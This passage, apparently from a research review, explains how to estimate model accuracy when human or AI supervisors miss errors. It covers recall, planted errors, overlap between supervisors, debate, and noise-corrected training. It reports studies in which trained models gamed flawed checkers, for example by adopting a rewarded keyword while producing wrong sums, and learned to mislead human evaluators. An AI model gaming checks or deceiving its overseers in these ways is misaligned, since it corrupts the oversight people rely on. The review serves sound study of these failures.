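Recall averages over the errors the model actually makes, whereas the ambiguity degree from an earlier section describes the wrong answer supervisors are least likely to reject.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general formula for AI models that grade other models' answers. It comes from work on medical screening tests in the 1970s and allows for a judge who also rejects a share φ of the correct answers:

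A = (ρ − R)/(ρ − φ).

The denominator is *Youden's index*, J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. With R at 10%, ρ at 0.5 and φ at 2%, the estimated accuracy is 83% instead of 80%.

Low recall also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose supervisors reject 10% of 1,000 answers and 50 of 100 known errors, so their estimated recall is 0.5. The estimated accuracy is then 80%, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points under the variance formula of Lee and colleagues. If supervisors instead reject 2% of the answers and 10 of the known errors, their estimated recall is 0.1. The estimated accuracy is still 80%, but the standard error is 7.5 points.

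### How training changes recall

Suppose supervisors reject 10% of a model's answers before training and 2% afterwards. If their recall stayed at 0.5, accuracy rose from 80% to 96%. If their recall fell from 0.5 to 0.1, accuracy stayed at 80%. If their recall fell to 0.05, accuracy dropped to 60%. We can't tell from the rejection rates alone which of these happened.

Recall can fall even if the model never learns to mislead anyone. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are errors that supervisors always reject, and 10% are errors that they never reject. If training removes the rejected answers and raises the probability of all the others by the same factor, 89% of the new model's answers are correct and 11% are wrong. The model has improved, but recall has fallen from 0.5 to zero because supervisors never reject the remaining errors. If those errors are easier to produce than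 correct answers, they may gain most of the freed probability, and accuracy then hardly rises.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of the automated checkers used in training language models. They conclude that a checker's errors shift as the model improves. They also point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, so few studies measure recall directly during training.

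In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made such measurements on arithmetic problems. They had a perfect checker for these problems and gave a second checker deliberate flaws. One flawed checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, so its recall was close to zero, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with the perfect checker. Another accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The word was rare at first, so this checker's initial recall looked excellent. But the model adopted a way of writing that included the word and produced wrong sums, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

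Those flaws were artificial. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the natural mistakes of AI judges that grade medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger judges check the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

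These shares don't measure the judge's recall, since they would also rise if the judge missed errors at a constant rate while the model ran out of real improvements to make. But a separate medical benchmark suggests that the answers did get worse. Under the weak judge, the model's score on that benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the judge's scores for the model's answers kept rising.

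Recall can drop more when the same judge assesses different models. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other easily visible errors. Strong models more often make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. If this judge rejected 5% of a model's answers, a recall of 68% would imply that the model's accuracy was 93%, while a recall of 17% would imply 71%.

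Recall doesn't always fall during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests always accept certain wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps in the tests inflated the training score by about 8 points, but the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. Gaps in checking seem to do the most harm when the model can find them and produce the wrong answers they let through.

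Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgments of a model's answers before and after the model was trained on an imperfect stand-in for human approval. The share of answers that people misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task, which is worse than chance, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. These figures include correct answers that people rejected, but people also became substantially more likely to accept wrong answers. When the training reward measured real correctness, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward is the likely cause.

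### Measuring recall with known errors

The most direct way to measure recall is to mix answers known to be wrong into the supervisors' workload and count the rejections. If supervisors reject 100 of 200 planted errors, their estimated recall is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.035. The less the planted errors resemble the model's own, the less reliable this estimate is. If recall is 0.5 for planted errors but 0.25 for real ones, a 10% rejection rate suggests that the model is 80% accurate when it is actually 60% accurate.

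The planted errors should therefore come from the model being judged, on questions whose answers someone else knows. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when an analyst measures a judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. On mathematics questions, one judge had a J of 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so reusing the error rates would cause little error. On biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen, and reusing the error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by J, so it causes the largest error when the judge is weak. Training also produces a new model, so analysts have to measure recall again between stages of the same training run.

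Planted errors from easier questions may still be useful for testing supervisors when nobody can answer the questions at issue. Zhou and colleagues found that harder problems made judges more likely to reject correct solutions, but had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. The strength of the model that wrote the solution mattered much more. An error by the current model on an easier question may therefore be a better test than an error by an older model on a hard one. However, all their problems had known answers, so the finding may not hold for questions that nobody has solved.

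### Questions resolved later

Later events show whether some answers were right, as when surgery confirms a diagnosis, a program fails in use, or a forecast can be compared with what happened. Analysts can use these outcomes to check how well supervisors catch real errors, but people usually act only on answers that supervisors accepted, so errors in rejected answers may never surface. If they don't, an analyst who looked only at the errors that surfaced would find that supervisors had caught none of them.

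If supervisors never reject a correct answer, an analyst can estimate their recall (the share of wrong answers they reject) and the accuracy of the answers by checking only accepted answers. Suppose supervisors reject 100 of 1,000 answers, and the analyst checks a random 180 of the other 900 and finds 20 wrong. About 100 of the 900 are then wrong, which makes about 200 wrong answers in total. Recall is therefore about 0.5, and about 80% of the answers are correct.

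The cases for follow-up have to be chosen at random, because those that resolve first are often simple. Errors that nobody notices also count as correct answers, which makes recall look too high. Developers may have trained a new model by the time the outcomes arrive, in which case the measured recall describes the old one.

### Overlap between supervisors

If two supervisors judge the same answers independently, their overlap gives an estimate of recall without any known answers. Suppose the first rejects 60 answers, the second rejects 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second supervisor's 50 rejections serve as known errors for the first, who caught 30 of them, a recall of 0.6. If that also holds for the errors the second one missed, the 60 rejections are 60% of all the errors, so there are

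60 × 50/30 = 100

wrong answers. Between them the two supervisors rejected 80, which leaves about 20 undetected. Ecologists use the same calculation to count animals that they catch, mark and release.

The calculation assumes that each supervisor is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the other misses it. The table shows what happens when this assumption is false.

| Situation | First rejects | Second rejects | Both reject | Estimated errors | True errors |
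|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, plus 100 errors that neither can see | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 200 |
| Each catches 90% of 100 easy errors and 10% of 100 hard ones | 100 | 100 | 82 | 122 | 200 |
| Specialists who mostly catch different errors | 60 | 50 | 10 | 300 | 100 |

In the second row, the supervisors share a blind spot, which can't be detected from their replies. In the third, they have no common training or bias, but both find the same errors hard to catch, and the estimate still misses 78 of the 200. In the last row, the supervisors are specialists with different expertise, and the estimate is too high. Together they caught every error, but few errors were caught by both, so the method wrongly infers that many went undetected.

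AI judges probably share many blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, though the weak judge erred about seven times as often. In a third of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement. An overlap estimate based on two such judges is therefore better read as a lower limit on the number of errors.

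Another option is to compare the training judge with a stronger one throughout training. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) records the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide a growing gap between them. But Zhou and colleagues give reason to think that the stronger judge's recall might also fall as the model improves, which would hide part of the decline.

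### Critiques, debate and combined ratings

A supervisor may catch more errors if another system points them out. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered a programming or logic problem and a weaker model judged the answer. In the baseline, the strong model argued for its answer and no critic replied. In the debate, a critic also examined the answer and stated whether it agreed.

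On three of five pairs of models, the critic lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, so recall rose by the same amount. The rate at which the judge rejected correct answers changed little. Debate had no effect on the other two pairs. For a model with 80% accuracy, raising recall from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the rejection rate from 10% to 12%, so the upper limit on accuracy would still be 88%.

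Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections rather than just summarise them. Where debate failed, neither condition held. Among the correct verdicts that reviewers examined, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from general ability. Checking the first condition in advance requires questions with known answers.

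Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The experiment tested only how answers were labelled, so it is unknown whether the gain would persist if a model were trained against the assisted judge. The critic's mistakes were mostly failures to object. If the critic and the answering model had the same training, they may well miss the same errors.

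Elasky and colleagues recount studies from 2022 and 2024 which found that written critiques from models help people find flaws, but that the critics also invent problems. A supervisor who believes an invented problem rejects a correct answer, so critiques that help supervisors catch more wrong answers can also make their rejections less reliable. Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game in 2025 and found that debate did best at a given gap in ability between overseer and model. The success rate of every method fell as the model grew stronger.

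Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish giving human raters an AI assistant from *hybridization*. In hybridization, people and AI systems rate answers separately, and a rule decides whose judgment to use for each item, for example by confidence. The simplest combination rejects an answer if either rater rejects it. If the two raters miss wrong answers independently, recalls of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.8. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same ones. This combination also rejects more correct answers. If each rater rejects 2% of them, together they may reject nearly 4%.

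Relying on raters' confidence avoids some of those mistakes, but only if raters feel unsure about the errors they miss. In preliminary results, Wen and colleagues found that training the model made people confidently accept wrong answers. A rule that trusts confident raters would accept those wrong answers too.

Developers can also repair a judge after finding its weaknesses. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, an AI judge's mistakes caused training to collapse in eight runs. Retraining the judge on inputs it had misjudged prevented all eight collapses, and the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42. But a new search still found inputs that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Combining several AI judges has helped less consistently. In one study, it closed at most 11% of the gap between correlated judges and independent ones.

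### Training with an imperfect checker

Suppose a training program gives an answer a reward of 0 if a checker rejects it and 1 otherwise. The average reward is then 1 − φ for a correct answer and 1 − ρ for a wrong one, so correct answers get J = ρ − φ more. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model of training that accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and collapses if it is negative. For accuracy to rise in this model, recall therefore only has to exceed the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, any recall above zero is enough.

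In that model, low recall slows learning but doesn't change the final result. When φ is zero, the time needed to bring errors down to a given low level eventually grows as 1/√ρ, so a recall of 0.25 doubles it. Results from experiments with random mistakes are broadly consistent with this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), the peak score on programming tests was 0.892 when the checker accepted 5% of wrong programs and rejected 5% of correct ones. It was 0.878 when the checker accepted half of the wrong programs, and 0.781 when it also rejected half of the correct ones and so carried no information. Each score comes from a run with a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

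Other work finds that mistakes also lower the final accuracy. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) include a common penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They prove that training with a noisy checker then settles at a lower accuracy, because the noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty. The size of the drop depends on the penalty coefficient. By their formula, a model that starts at 30% accuracy with a coefficient of 1 ends near 100% with full recall but near 60% with a recall of 0.5. With a coefficient of 0.5, it ends near 100% at both recall levels. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also found, for two small models on school mathematics, that the loss in accuracy persisted after a large increase in computation.

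Corrections for these mistakes use the same two ideas as those for uneven rejections. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives one correction of each kind. The backward correction inverts the two-by-two table that links the true verdict to the observed one. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the corrected reward is 1 for an answer it accepts and 1 − 1/ρ for one it rejects. With a recall of 0.5, a rejection counts as −1, so a wrong answer earns +1 half the time and −1 otherwise, which averages to zero. With a recall of 0.1, a rejection counts as −9. The average corrected reward over all answers is 1 − R/ρ, the accuracy estimate at the start of this section.

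This correction needs both error rates, and its rewards become noisier as J shrinks. When the error rates are the same for every answer, it only shifts and rescales the reward. Many training algorithms subtract the average reward within each group of answers and divide by the spread. This would cancel the shift and rescaling, so Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues apply their corrections after this step. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

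The forward correction reweights the training steps so that on average they point in the right direction, and it needs only φ. A weight of φ on accepted answers and −(1 − φ) on rejected ones has this effect. A correct answer's weight then averages

(1 − φ) × φ − φ × (1 − φ) = 0,

and a wrong answer's weight averages −J. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, φ is zero, and the method becomes the negative-only training of the previous section. Supervisors who only ever reject wrong answers therefore don't need to know their recall in order to train a model, though they still need it to measure the result.

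These corrections have produced modest measured gains with real judges. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated their judges' error rates from labelled examples, and their correction added up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based checker. To estimate φ for that correction, a small model rechecked about a tenth of the rejections during training.

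Both corrections assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of rejection, but the programming tests that Zhang studied pass the same wrong programs every time. If a checker never rejects a certain error, the backward correction rewards that error as much as a correct answer, and the forward correction never penalises it. In one test that Gupta and Joshi describe, the mistaken labels followed the model's own typical errors, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against gaps in a checker that a model can learn to exploit.

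Occasional use of a perfect checker helps with such gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using one at every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the flawed checker rewarded.
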